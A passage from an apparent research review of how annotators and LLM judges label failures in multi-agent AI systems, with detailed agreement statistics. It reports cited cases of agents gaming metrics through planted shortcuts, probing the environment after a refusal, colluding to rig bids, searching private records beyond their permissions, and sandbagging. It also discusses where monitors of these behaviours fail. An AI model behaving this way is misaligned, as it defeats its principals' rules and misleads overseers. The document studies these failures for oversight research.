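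This is specification gaming under the two conditions that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues use, because the researchers hadn't intended the action and it earned a full score. Environment probing is therefore the closest these schemes have to a gaming code. But the agent openly told a colleague how it had found the answer, and it may have interpreted the missing connection as a fault to work around rather than a prohibition.

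A second run suggests that an agent could easily make that mistake. One analyst did have web access, but its built-in tool for fetching pages rejected two requests. The analyst told its colleague that it couldn't look anything up, and the team scored 0. The paper calls this failure *undiscovered capability*, because the analyst never tried a request from the command line, which worked for another analyst.

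An agent with access is therefore right to look for another route after a refusal, but an agent without access may be committing a conduct failure if it does the same. An agent that sees only the refusal may not know whether it has access. The match with FM-1.2 is also loose, because credentials and network settings enforced the limits in addition to prompts. An agent could cross a limit of that kind without disobeying any written description of its role.

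### Collusion has no counterpart in MAST

*Collusion against the mechanism* means that agents coordinate to defeat rules that a principal relies on. In a simulated car market where several agents each represented a different buyer, two of them agreed that one would hold back its offers so that the seller wouldn't see them competing.

MAST has no equivalent label because the agents in its teams are supposed to coordinate. If the programmer and tester agents agreed to approve each other's work, a MAST annotator could record the skipped tests but would have no label for the agreement.

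Collusion resembles gaming, since the buyers follow the outward form of the market while removing the competition it depends on. However, no model colluded unless a prompt encouraged it. One agent cited a "charter" that told the buyers to compare notes. When encouraged, some models colluded in almost every market while others consistently refused, and an agent running on Opus called the proposal bid rigging.

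This comparison is better evidence of a cause than any label is, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the behaviour changed with it. The cause was an instruction, combined with some agents' willingness to follow it. The result doesn't suggest that agents devise such schemes unprompted. It also can't fully separate the effects of the models from those of the software around them, since each model ran only in software that suited it.

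### Is a separate code evidence about the cause?

| Scheme | Data | Unit | Labels nearest to disobedience | Code for drift | Code for gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAST | 1,642 traces | Run | FM-1.1, FM-1.2 | Task derailment, in part | None |
| TRAIL, Deshpande and colleagues | 148 traces | Span | Instruction non-compliance | Goal deviation, whatever its cause | None |
| Who&When, Zhang and colleagues | 184 failures | Agent and step | None; reasons in free text | None | None |
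| AgentRx, as described by Mazaheri and Mazaheri | 115 failed runs | First unrecoverable step | Constraint violation, goal misinterpretation | None | None |
| Sentry, Ji and colleagues | Runs on four benchmarks | Last five cycles of one agent | Objective drift | Objective drift, whatever its cause | None |
| A²-Failures, *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* | Over 2,500 runs | Each agent, judged against its principal | Scope distortion, instruction over evidence, environment probing | None | Environment probing and collusion, in part |

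Sentry provides the best argument that detailed failure labels do more than describe a failure and contain some information about what will help. Ji and colleagues varied how Sentry looked up advice and measured its average reward on unseen shopping tasks. The reward was 0.33 with random advice, 0.43 with advice matched to the broad type of failure, and 0.50 with advice also matched to the detailed labels.

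That isn't quite information about the cause. The result pools seven labels, so it doesn't show that the objective drift label in particular was useful. Much of the advice under that label amounts to a reminder of the user's constraints, which can correct both an agent that forgot them and one that was ignoring them for a higher score.

A list of labels can also influence the diagnosis. Mazaheri and Mazaheri report that models' agreement with the intended labels can change substantially when the models describe a failure without seeing the list. Their traces were synthetic and no human checked them, so the result is only a warning. Still, an annotator whose list includes "objective drift" will probably find more of it than one whose list doesn't.

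Most separate codes describe behaviour in more detail without identifying its cause. The exceptions are those where the cause is visible in the trace, as with malicious outside text, or where the researchers planted it, as with the private instructions and the encouragement to collude. "Goal deviation" and "objective drift" have no such evidence of a cause, so it would be safer to read their counts as departures from the task. Adding "specification gaming" to MAST as a fifteenth label would have the same weakness unless annotators also recorded the metric and whether breaking the instruction had raised the score.

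## How far do annotators agree when they apply failure labels?

The fourteen existing MAST labels, and any gaming label added to them, are useful only if different annotators apply them to the same traces. Researchers check this by having several annotators label one set of traces and comparing the results. If agreement is low, the published percentages depend on who read the traces. Even high agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right, because annotators can share a mistake.

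### Agreement expected by chance

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of decisions on which two annotators match. For a rare label, raw agreement is high almost regardless of how well the annotators read the traces. If each annotator marked 2 of 100 traces at random, they would still match on about 96, because both would leave nearly all traces unmarked.

Cohen's kappa corrects for these accidental matches:

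κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each annotator marked as many traces as they actually did but picked them at random.

Suppose two annotators look for role disobedience (FM-1.2) in 100 traces from the prime-number team. Each marks two traces, but they have only one in common. They agree on that trace and on the 97 that neither marked, so pₒ is 0.98. By chance, both would mark a given trace with probability 0.02 × 0.02 and both would leave it unmarked with probability 0.98 × 0.98, so pₑ is 0.9608. This gives κ = 0.0192 / 0.0392, or about 0.49. If each annotator instead marked half the traces and they again differed on two, pₒ would still be 0.98, but pₑ would be 0.5 and κ would be 0.96.

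This dependence on a label's frequency is called the prevalence problem. In the example, 0.49 still describes the annotators' agreement on role disobedience better than 98% does, because when one annotator marked a trace, the other had marked it only half the time. The more serious weakness is that κ is unstable for rare labels. It would have been 1 if the annotators had chosen the same two traces, and slightly below 0 if they had chosen none in common.

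Published studies also show that high raw agreement can come with a much lower κ. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) studies agents that diagnose faults in networks of small software services. Two reviewers accepted or rejected 500 diagrams of how a fault had spread. They agreed on 97.4% of decisions, but κ was only 0.59 because each accepted about 97% of the diagrams. In *Where Did the Repair First Go Wrong?* (2026), which studies agents that repair security flaws, two annotators agreed on only 54 of 60 decisions but reached a κ of 0.74. The less common answer made up roughly a quarter of those decisions, so chance explains less of the agreement. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) reports two labels with 99% raw agreement in the same comparison, one with a κ of 0.80 and the other with 0.54.

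Some researchers add a measure that is less sensitive to prevalence. PABAK (prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa) fixes chance agreement at one half for a yes-or-no label, and Gwet's AC1 sets it low when one answer dominates. For the two annotators who each marked two traces and had one in common, PABAK is 0.96 and AC1 is 0.98. These figures are high because the annotators agreed that 97 traces did not contain the failure, which is expected for a rare failure. The share of marks that match is more informative for a rare label. Here it is 50%, because two of the four marks were on the same trace.

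### MAST's three rounds

Cemri and colleagues used κ to measure agreement in the three drafting rounds described earlier, in which three annotators labelled five traces at a time. The first two versions of the paper give a κ of 0.24 for the first round, 0.92 for the second and 0.84 for the third. The published figure of 0.88 is the average for the last two rounds.

Leaving out the opening round is reasonable because the definitions changed after it, but the average then covers only ten traces, five from each later round. With fourteen labels, five traces require 70 yes-or-no decisions from each annotator. If an annotator applies about three labels to a trace, a κ of 0.84 means that two annotators differed on three or four of the 70 decisions, and a κ of 0.92 means about two. The gap between the later rounds is therefore negligible. In the opening round, they would have differed on about 18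 decisions, so agreement improved greatly after the revision.

A single κ for all the labels can hide poor agreement on some of them. Cemri and colleagues report one κ per round, which suggests that they pooled the labels. Pooling gives annotators credit for knowing which labels are common. If two annotators each mark one label in 90% of traces and another in 10%, choosing the traces at random, κ for either label alone is 0 because they agree only as often as chance predicts. Pooling the two labels raises κ to 0.64, because the annotators still match on 82% of decisions but chance now predicts only 50%.

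Those proportions are plausible. In the MetaGPT runs with CodeLlama, the judge found task disobedience in 94 of 100 traces and role disobedience in 12. Random marking wouldn't produce a pooled κ of 0.88, but agreement on a rare label such as role disobedience (FM-1.2) could still be much weaker.

### What discussion does to agreement

Annotators who talk between rounds usually agree more afterwards. This may be partly because they write better definitions, which anyone can use later, and partly because they develop shared habits that they never write down. For example, the two HyperAgent navigators described earlier behaved in much the same way but received different labels. The annotators may have had a good reason, but a newcomer with only the definitions would struggle to assign the same labels.

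Cemri and colleagues used new traces in each round, so the annotators couldn't repeat answers they had already agreed on. But the same three people labelled every round, so the figures don't show whether the agreement came from clearer definitions or shared habits. Finding out would require new annotators to apply the final definitions without speaking to the original group.

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), which traces a single model's wrong answers back to parts of its input, reports agreement before and after a discussion. The two annotators initially agreed on 71% of one set of 21 cases. After they aligned their definitions, they agreed on 88% of judgements of the same kind. The 95% confidence interval for the initial figure runs from 50% to 86%, so some of the gain could be due to chance. The main results use only the labels from after the discussion.

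Consensus can also remove disagreement from a dataset. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three expert annotators read failed multi-agent runs and named the responsible agent and the step where the failure began, much as Who&When requires. In the independent first round, Krippendorff's alpha (α), a relative of κ that works with any number of annotators, was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. The annotators then reviewed the uncertain cases together, and the released labels are unanimous. The first-round disagreement still matters when the labels are used to score an automated method, because a method marked wrong may have given an answer that one of the annotators also gave at first.

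### How many role violations did the annotators see?

Cemri and colleagues report no κ for individual labels, and their study could hardly have produced a useful one for FM-1.2. This label made up 0.5% of all labels in the second version of the paper and 1.5% in the current one. At about three labels per trace, it should appear in roughly 1.5% to 4.5% of traces. Fifteen traces would then contain 0.2 to 0.7 cases on average, with a 50% to 80% chance of containing none.

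This is a rough estimate, because the percentages come mostly from the LLM judge and the rate varies widely between teams. Including a few traces from a team like ChatDev with CodeLlama, where the judge labeled 45 of 100 runs with role disobedience, would raise the number. But even with two or three cases, κ would depend heavily on a single decision. If no annotator applies the label, pₒ and pₑ are both 1 and the formula divides zero by zero.

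The human labels that the MAST team released don't fill the gap. The current version of the paper marks 210 traces as human-annotated, but the released file from the agreement study has only 19. Those 19 come from four rounds, whereas early versions of the paper describe three rounds of five traces each. The four rounds used 18, 17, 17 and 14 failure modes, and according to the accompanying notes, the codes are not comparable between rounds. If the published rounds are among these four, at most one of the two rounds behind the 0.88 agreement score can have used the present fourteen labels.

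The file records each annotator's yes or no for every label, so a reader could calculate a separate κ for FM-1.2. That κ would be based on about five traces labeled under the current definitions. At a rate of 4.5%, annotators would have to read over 400 traces to collect twenty cases. They could save time by sampling teams that often overstep their roles, but the resulting κ would apply to that sample, not to the whole dataset.

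*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) uses another taxonomy and has enough cases for a comparison. It studies teams of agents that discuss medical questions, and reports κ for each failure mode based on 330 cases that two experts both labelled. The average κ is 0.76. κ is 0.69 for a mismatch between assigned roles and clinical tasks, and 0.88 for an agent that fails to use its specialist knowledge in its role.

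Both modes differ from FM-1.2. A mismatch may be the fault of whoever assigned the roles, and an agent that doesn't use its expertise has not taken over another agent's job. Still, the results suggest that experts might agree on role disobedience if they had enough examples. The lowest κ in the list, 0.65, is for reasoning distorted by authority bias, where the annotator has to judge why an agent came to its view.

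### The judge that applied most of the labels

Most MAST labels come from o1, so the published percentages depend more on its agreement with human annotators than on the annotators' agreement with each other. Its κ against the human labels was 0.58 when the prompt contained only the definitions and 0.77 when worked examples were added. With the examples, o1 matched 94% of the human decisions.

The 94% is less impressive than it sounds. Together with a κ of 0.77, it implies that only about 15% of the decisions were positive, so a judge that never reported a failure would have matched about 85% of them. A 6% error rate across fourteen labels also means nearly one wrong decision per trace on average.

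Such errors distort the counts of rare labels most. If the mistakes were spread evenly across labels, o1 would be wrong about FM-1.2 in 6% of traces, which is more than the share of traces to which it applies that label. The mistakes probably aren't spread evenly, and o1 may rarely apply the role disobedience label wrongly. But without an error rate for each label, we can't tell whether the rise in FM-1.2 from 0.5% to 1.5% of labels reflects more real cases or more false alarms.

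It is also unclear how far the 0.77 generalises. The paper gives conflicting accounts of the validation sample and of a further κ of 0.79 on systems outside the original five. The sample's composition matters because the examples in the prompt raised κ by 0.19. If examples and test traces came from the same few systems and the same annotators, o1 may have picked up the annotators' habits as well as their definitions.

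Later users of MAST have taken the 0.77 as a reference point. Sowietzki and colleagues compare it with the 87.5% exact agreement they obtained on the main failure mode of each run, but the two figures measure different tasks. Choosing the same one of fourteen modes is harder than agreeing on fourteen separate yes-or-no questions when most answers are no, so 87.5% could well be the better result, depending on how often one mode dominates. In one of their conditions, 58% of failed runs have the same main failure, so two annotators will often match by choosing the most common mode.

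The comparison in *MAESTRO* showed that judges also disagree with each other. The paper attributes this to the subjectivity of judging a failure from its meaning alone. Missing evidence probably contributed, because the judges saw only the team's final response, which doesn't show whether the run ended properly. Judges that read the whole trace might agree more.

### New annotators with MAST's categories

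*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best test of whether MAST's definitions work outside the group that wrote them. The researchers derived four broader categories from MAST, ran AG2, Magentic-One and CrewAI on web tasks, and kept 536 failed runs. After training on practice examples, three annotators separately assigned every category that applied and chose a main one. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' κ, a version of κ for three or more annotators.

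| Category | κ | Runs where all three agreed |
|---|---|---|
| C1 Behaviour that conflicts with a constraint | 0.70 | 91% |
| C2 Repeated or stalled progress | 0.37 | 69% |
| C3 Unresolved problem while running | 0.72 | 79% |
| C4 Plan, action and outcome don't match | 0.69 | 83% |
| Main category | 0.62 | 86% |

C1 is the closest category to FM-1.1, and its κ of 0.70 is respectable but well below MAST's 0.88, even though these annotators had only four categories to apply. The gap may mean that MAST's agreement depended partly on who its annotators were. It could also come from harder traces or from merging several failure modes into each category, and the two versions of κ are not strictly comparable.

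C2 had the weakest agreement, which is surprising because repetition looks like the easiest failure to spot. Annotators have to decide when a second attempt counts as stalling rather than persistence, and they evidently used different thresholds.

A fourth annotator then reviewed everything and could overrule the others. The final categories differed from the combined initial labels in 113 runs (21%). The reviewer removed C1, the label for a broken constraint, from 16 runs in which all three annotators had assigned it.

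The agreement figures can also be used to estimate roughly what the three annotators first chose as the main failure. On average, two of them chose the same main category in 90% of runs. Since κ was only 0.62, chance agreement must have been about 73%, so one category must have received about 84% of the choices. By the same calculation, C1 is the only category the annotators assigned often enough to reach that share. In the final annotation, however, C1 is the main category in only 23% of runs. Unless one of the published figures is wrong, the annotators first chose a broken constraint as the main failure in more than four out of five runs, and the reviewer changed that choice in most of those runs.

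Almost every failed run breaks some requirement of the task, so annotators can nearly always defend the label "disobeyed a constraint". An annotator who looks for a more specific failure will often find an unresolved error or a plan that the agent didn't follow. Two groups can therefore report very different rates of disobedience for the same traces, even when the annotators within each group agree closely.

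Agreement also depends on how narrow the question is. Luan and colleagues asked annotators for the earliest step at which someone could have intervened, and all three chose the same step in 74% of runs. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), annotators could mark several steps as failures. Of the steps marked by at least one annotator, only 16% were marked by all three and 56% by just one. The researchers conclude that a failure can have several legitimate explanations, so a dataset that allows only one right answer per failure is misleading. That may be true of some runs, but the same pattern would appear if annotators had overlooked steps.

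Broader categories are usually easier to agree on. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) measures agreement between a set of rules and a human annotator in classifying the failures of coding agents. κ was 0.80 at the coarsest of three levels and fell to 0.71 and 0.68 as the categories became finer. If the same holds for MAST, its totals for the three categories are more dependable than its figures for neighbouring labels such as FM-1.1 and FM-2.3.

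### Confirming a label is easier than finding one

Several of the high agreement figures come from reviewers who were checking an existing label. In *Beyond Fault Localization*, two reviewers accepted or rejected a sample of 180 failure labels and agreed on 97.2% of them, with a κ of 0.53. They seldom objected to the proposed label, but they might not have chosen the same one without seeing it first. In a different part of the study, two of the researchers independently coded 154 failed diagnoses, using a list of codes settled in advance, and gave identical sets of codes to 93.5% of the diagnoses.

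*MASIF* measured agreement on both tasks using 45 traces, many of them from the MAST dataset. Two annotators reviewed 73 failures that an LLM judge had found. Both kept 64 of them, and they rejected none in common. Their raw agreement was 88%, but κ is at most 0, because random rejections would be expected to overlap a little. When the annotators looked for failures the judge had missed, they found 21 in total, but only 5 of these were found by both.

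The annotators agreed on 88% of the proposed failures but on only 24% of the ones they had to find themselves. Biologists use the overlap between two catches to estimate how many animals they missed in both. The same method suggests that the judge missed up to 34 failures, and that both annotators may have missed as many as 13 of those. The estimate assumes that every finding is genuine and that all failures are equally easy to spot, and the second assumption is especially doubtful.

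This matters for role disobedience because the label is so rare. A reviewer who sees "FM-1.2" attached to a trace can look for a message that fits the label and will probably find one. A reviewer who receives an unlabeled trace, perhaps thousands of lines long, may not notice that a product officer made a decision that belonged to the chief executive. Checking existing labels will therefore catch some false positives but won't find the cases that annotators missed.

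*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) handles annotator agreement better than most papers. It builds a taxonomy from published papers and from problems recorded on GitHub. Two reviewers named each failure, and their agreement (κ) was 0.72 on the papers and 0.81 on the GitHub cases. One reviewer was a language model, so the researchers call this human–LLM agreement rather than agreement between people. Software had also suggested candidate labels, which could have pulled both reviewers towards the same answer.

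To guard against that, they trained a second person on separate cases, then had that person label a sample without seeing any earlier labels or model output. The sample contained 150 failures, 80 records from papers and 50 steps where nothing had gone wrong. Including those 50 steps helps reveal whether an annotator reports failures that aren't there, which datasets made only of failed runs can't test as directly.

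### Agreement on what happened and on why

In all these studies, people describe or locate a failure. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) compares that kind of judgement with one closer to a cause, the label "compositional collapse". This label means that a model identifies a necessary detail of a mathematics problem and then drops or misuses it. In the prime-number team, the equivalent would be a programmer that acknowledges the ban on imports and then forgets it, rather than one that never registered it.

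Claude Sonnet 5, acting as judge, labelled the answers of twelve models to problems in eleven languages. Native speakers then read 179 of the transcripts. They agreed with the judge almost perfectly on whether the final answer was correct (κ = 0.93), but barely above chance on whether a wrong answer was a case of collapse (κ = 0.09). Prevalence doesn't explain the low figure, because raw agreement was only 51%, and PABAK and AC1 were also close to zero.

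Beesetty had a second group of native speakers label the same wrong answers. The two groups agreed at 0.66 on the cases where both gave a definite answer, which suggests that people can apply such a label with some consistency. When he gave the original judge model the instructions that the people had received, its agreement with the second group rose from 0.15 to 0.64 on the same transcripts. Those instructions had a narrower definition, an example and a simpler question. With its original prompt, the judge had reported collapse far too often by the people's standard.

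This is a more extreme version of o1's jump from 0.58 to 0.77. A low κ between a judge and a person may result from a flawed prompt, and only a second person can show whether the label itself is workable. Beesetty acknowledges that the experiment has limits. Everyone in the successful comparisons saw the same example, so they may have shared a narrow reading of the label that other people wouldn't adopt. The study also concerns single models solving short problems, and a trace from a team of agents gives readers many more chances to disagree.

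Some of the disagreement came from faulty problems. In one pair, a puppy owner's 702 puppies all had spots, but the Bengali and Chinese translations didn't mention the spots. Models that answered the translated question correctly were marked wrong. The judge called this collapse in 27 of 32 cases, while the two groups of people did so in only 4 and 8. A judge of agent teams could make the same mistake with the faulty test for 7 by blaming a programmer for a conflict between the tests and the description.

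Beesetty's results also show that when a scheme allows only one label per failure, the order in which categories are tested can change the results. Half of the wrong answers had evidence for more than one category, and the judge's software assigned whichever of those it tested first. Reordering the tests raised the share of failures labeled as collapse from 26% to 76%, though the evidence was the same. MAST avoids this problem by allowing several labels per run. Lu and Zhang's judge does not, because it reports one failure mode at a time, and neither do rankings of main failures like those of Luan and colleagues.

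Beesetty's two groups had something like a cause to agree on, because a model's written reasoning can show that it noticed a detail. Annotators can apply most MAST labels without identifying even that much about a failure's cause. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* found that wrong deliberation about the state of the task was among the three most common origins for all ten frequent labels. Two annotators could therefore agree on all ten without learning where any failure began. They could also give the tester's false report the same four labels, with a κ of 1, and still disagree about whether the tester was gaming the planner's approval.

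## How reliably can annotators recognise gaming or drift in a trace?

It appears that no published study has had annotators sort the failures of multi-agent systems into error, drift and gaming. The closest studies cover a single cause, or something related such as deception, and many use agents that work alone. Their results range from near-perfect agreement to almost none, depending largely on how much the annotators knew before they opened the trace.

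### When the annotators know the shortcut

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents three kinds of machine-learning problem. The agent had to write a program that makes predictions from a table of data and raise the program's score on a public test set. Each kind of problem contained a planted shortcut that raises this score but is useless on a second test set hidden from the agent.

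In one kind, each row of the table belongs to an entity, such as a user, and the same entities appear in the training data and the public test. An agent can look up an entity's average answer in the training data instead of learning to predict the answer. The hidden test has only new entities, so a program that relies on the lookup does much worse there. In another kind, near-copies of the public test rows sit in the training data with the same answers. In the last kind, a coin flip decides each answer, so a program that doesn't cheat scores about 50%.

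Two LLM judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, decided whether each of 1,258 runs involved reward hacking. They gave the same verdict on 93.6% of runs (κ = 0.87). Agreement varied with the model that did the work, from κ = 0.74 for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.96 for GPT-5.4, and varied more with the kind of problem.

| Planted shortcut | Runs Claude Opus 4.6 flagged | Runs GPT-5.4 flagged | Same verdict | κ |
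|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated users | 81% | 84% | 96.7% | 0.89 |
| Near-copies | 72% | 73% | 97.6% | 0.94 |
| Nothing to learn | 12% | 21% | 86.4% | 0.52 |

The judges had a lot of help. Their prompt named the shortcut in each kind of problem, and they could read the finished program and compare its public score with its hidden one. For example, a lookup of users' averages is visible in the code, and the drop in the hidden score confirms that it is a shortcut.

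The judges had less evidence to work with on the coin-flip problems. An agent can gain a few points on these by trying many models and keeping whichever happens to fit the public answers, which leaves a program that looks ordinary. Both judges flagged 41 of the 96 runs that at least one of them flagged, and in all 41 they relied on evidence from the course of the run and not from the code alone. Prasad and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different thresholds for how large a gain could be luck.

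Even the high figures don't measure agreement about motive. Under the judges' prompt, a run counts as reward hacking whether the agent exploited the shortcut deliberately or ordinary optimisation happened to produce a program that relies on it. An agent that never noticed the repeated users, but whose method came to rely on them, gets the same verdict as one that went looking for them. Anyone who wants to separate gaming from error would have to sort the flagged runs again.

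The same runs also show that a program can game the metric without clearly disobeying its instructions. In half of them, the agent was told to get the best score and not to use the public test answers, but was told nothing about repeated users. In the other half, it was also told not to rely on overlapping entities, duplicates or similar shortcuts. A program that looks up users' averages games the metric in both halves but clearly disobeys the task specification only in the second. A MAST annotator who went by the written instructions would therefore apply FM-1.1 to some of these programs and not to others that do exactly the same thing.

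Annotators can also agree closely on deception when the setting gives an agent a reason to deceive. In *Lies We Can See* (2026), two people labelled acts of deception in 48 logs of a game in which an imposter tries to mislead the other players. They still reached a κ of 0.79 with 23 detailed labels. But an imposter has a reason to deceive from the start, so the annotators only had to decide which of its actions were deceptive, not whether it had a hidden aim.

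*TRACE* (2026) comes closest to a test of this kind for drift. Three raters independently confirmed or rejected proposed labels on traces with injected drift, and 98.1% of their verdicts fell in one category. They also reviewed 46 ordinary traces and unanimously found no drift. This is reassuring about the labels, but confirming a proposed label is easier than finding a failure unaided. Some of the drift was also in the world or the constraints rather than the objective, and a reader who can spot a changed constraint may not spot a changed objective.

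Even when a run is known to contain gaming, some parts of it can be hard to label. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) uses 103 runs on problems with deliberately faulty tests, where passing reveals gaming. An LLM judge marked which sentence-length segments of each run were hacking, and it reached an F1 of 0.78 against human labels. A judge of a multi-agent trace would also have to decide which agent's sentences matter.

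### Why 92% agreement can mean very little

In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) asked a question closer to one about cause. They use "authorization drift" to mean that an agent goes beyond what it is permitted to do while still pursuing the user's goal, without anyone telling it to. In their example, an agent has to draft a follow-up email from a contact record it already has, but it also searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft. The objective stays the same, so this is not goal drift. A MAST annotator would probably record it as disobedience of the task or the role.

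A fixed rule detects these violations by comparing each tool call with a list, so nobody has to judge whether one occurred. Three LLM judges then assessed the first violation in each of 600 runs, deciding whether it advanced the task and whether the trace contained evidence of a mistake. By majority vote, 97.4% of these violations advanced the task, including 12.0% that also showed evidence of a mistake.

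The judges agreed 92.4% of the time on how the violation related to the task. Gwet's AC1 was 0.921, which looks excellent, but Fleiss' κ was 0.045, barely above chance. Both coefficients correct the same 92.4% for chance agreement and differ only in their estimates of it.

This is the prevalence problem again. The published figures imply that the judges chose one particular answer roughly 96% of the time, so chance agreement is about 92% under κ but about 4% under AC1.

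AC1 is the fairer summary if the question is whether most violations served the task. It helps little in separating purposeful violations from mistakes, because that depends on the rare cases where a judge answered something other than "advances the task", and κ shows that the judges seldom picked the same ones. A judge that always answered "advances the task", regardless of the trace, would have agreed with these three at least as often as they agreed with each other.

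The imbalance arises partly because Cao and colleagues built every task in the benchmark around an unauthorised shortcut that is useful but unnecessary, so most violations were bound to help. A better test of the judges would include a fair number of violations the researchers knew to be mistakes, such as calls to a tool whose description had been garbled. Agreement on a second set of labels, for the reasons behind the failures, had a κ of 0.085. Cao and colleagues call this labelling a sensitivity analysis and don't claim that it reveals the models' intent.

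*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) found a similar gap between seeing a failure and explaining it. In that paper, "drift" means that an agent answers from an outdated fact. LLM judges agreed reasonably well on whether a failure was drift, but on why the agent had used the wrong fact, κ was between 0.00 and 0.09. Two people reached 0.80 when they described the visible failure without knowing the categories, but only 0.43 when they had to decide whether it was drift. The human figures are rough, because the percentages are consistent with a sample of only about a dozen cases. Still, Beesetty found the same pattern with mathematics problems, where people and a judge agreed about the answer but not about the reason for it.

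### Influence in conversations between agents

In a team, one agent may act in response to another, and the annotator has to decide what each was trying to do. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) set up conversations in which one agent asks another to approve something it should reject, such as code with a security flaw. They told the first agent to win approval by persuasion, deception or coercion. LLM graders judged whether it had tried to do this and whether it had broken its prompt, for example by making false claims when its instructions allowed only persuasion.

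The researchers wrote the agent's motive into its prompt, but agents sometimes ignored their instructions. An assigned motive is therefore not a dependable label for what an agent did, and the researchers still needed the graders to look for violations, such as refusing to influence the other agent or changing the request itself.

A motive can also be hard to recognise from messages alone, because an argument meant to win approval can look just like one the agent has good grounds for. Similarly, the programmer's confident summary to the tester may be an honest report by an agent that believes its code works, or an attempt to stop the tester from looking closely.

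*CONSCIENTIA* (2026) reports a similar difficulty in a simulated New York, where agents travel to a destination and others may try to mislead them. Three LLM judges rated 200 journeys. They agreed far more on how directly an agent pursued its destination than on how susceptible it was to manipulation, where pairwise κ ranged from 0.13 to 0.30. The paper attributes the low agreement to the difficulty of telling a harmless detour from a subtle manipulation. An annotator looking for goal drift would have to make the same distinction whenever an agent strays after talking to another agent.

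### Judges with different thresholds

Some researchers ask for a score instead of a yes or no. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) had agents repair broken software services while traffic continued, then asked LLM judges to rate how suspicious each run was on a scale from 0 to 1. A score of 0.3 or more marks an attempt at reward hacking, such as looking for solution files, even if the attempt had no effect on the outcome. A score of 0.85 or more marks an exploit, in which the agent typically set out to pass the checks without making the intended repair.

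Four judges scored the same 2,272 of the study's 3,000 runs. The model providers' safeguards blocked the scoring of many of the others.

| Judge | Runs flagged at either level | κ with GPT-6 Astra | Rank correlation with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.0% | 0.12 | 0.63 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.2% | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28.4% | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.3% | – | – |

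Opus 5.5 and Astra ranked the runs in much the same order, yet their κ is low. They put 51.0% of runs in the same category, and the most they could have reached, given how many runs each flagged, was 51.9%. Astra must therefore have flagged nearly every run that Opus 5.5 did and many more. They disagreed almost entirely about how suspicious a run had to look before they flagged it. Opus 5 and Gemini, for instance, also disagreed about which runs were worse, with a rank correlation of only 0.54.

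These scores are therefore more useful for choosing which runs a person should read first than for estimating how common gaming is. The share of suspicious runs is 15% or 68%, depending on the judge, and Fu and colleagues say that the comparison gives no evidence that any judge is more accurate. Two judges might also rank runs similarly because both give higher scores to long, untidy runs in which an agent opened many files, rather than because they detect gaming.

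### When judges agree and are wrong

Prasad and colleagues compared their two judges with human labels on 25 usable cases, most of them chosen because they were difficult. Each judge matched the human label in 19 cases (76%). The judges agreed with each other in 23 cases, and their shared verdict matched the human label in 18 of those (78%), so a shared verdict was barely more accurate than either judge alone. If the judges had made their mistakes independently, they would have agreed in about 16 cases, and their shared verdicts would have been right about nine times in ten.

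The sample is small and deliberately hard, and the people may have been wrong in some of the five cases. Prasad and colleagues also tested whether judges were lenient towards agents from their own model family, the most obvious shared bias, and found no significant effect. A third judge from another family agreed closely with both. These checks rule out that kind of favouritism, but not a misreading that all three models share or one that comes from the prompt.

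*A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes an LLM judge that was misled by its prompt. The researchers gave false facts to some agents in a team, and the judge flagged any output that contained one, even if the agent was only reporting a colleague's mistake. A tester who wrote "the programmer claims that 7 is not prime" would have counted as hallucinating. Three new judges labelled what each output asserted separately from what it attributed to someone else, with κ between 0.75 and 0.79. When scored the old way, their labels largely reproduced the original judge's flags, so adding judges without changing the question would have increased agreement without correcting the mistake.

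Human annotators can also miss the same things. In the study by Luan and colleagues, a fourth annotator reviewed the work of the other three and added 123 category labels that none of them had assigned.

The usual remedy is a collection of traces whose labels people have checked carefully, such as METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025). METR, which evaluates AI agents, had begun using language models to monitor its tests but had no ground truth to check the monitors against. The dataset contains runs with behaviour such as reward hacking or sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability), and runs that reviewers confirmed as benign.

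Some of the misbehaviour in MALT is natural, and some comes from agents prompted to misbehave. When researchers tell an agent to cheat, they know why it cheated, but it may cheat more openly than one that wasn't told to. Natural runs are more realistic, but their labels still depend on the reviewers' judgement.

A checked dataset can also make a monitor look better than it will be in use. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking, samples 167 hacking and 167 honest transcripts from MALT. If a monitor caught 90% of hacking runs and wrongly flagged 5% of honest ones, about 95% of its flags on this sample would be right. If only 2% of a team's runs involved hacking, about 27% of the same monitor's flags would be right.

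### What an agent writes about its own conduct

If an agent writes down why it did something, the annotator may not have to infer the reason. Prasad and colleagues had another model read what the agents wrote in the 681 runs that both judges had flagged. In 43%, the agent identified the shortcut and presented it as a successful method. In 17%, it questioned whether the method was valid, and in 33% it mentioned only general worries about overfitting or whether the result would carry over to new data. Most of the rest contained no sign of awareness.

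An agent that calls its method invalid and submits it anyway provides some of the best evidence of gaming that a trace can contain, because it has noticed the problem. The evidence is more ambiguous when the agent describes the shortcut as a success. It may think that averaging a user's past values is good practice, and half of the prompts gave it no reason to think otherwise. The paper's broadest figure for awareness, 92%, includes general worries about overfitting, which many careful programmers would express about honest work. The agent identified the shortcut or questioned its validity in 59% of runs.

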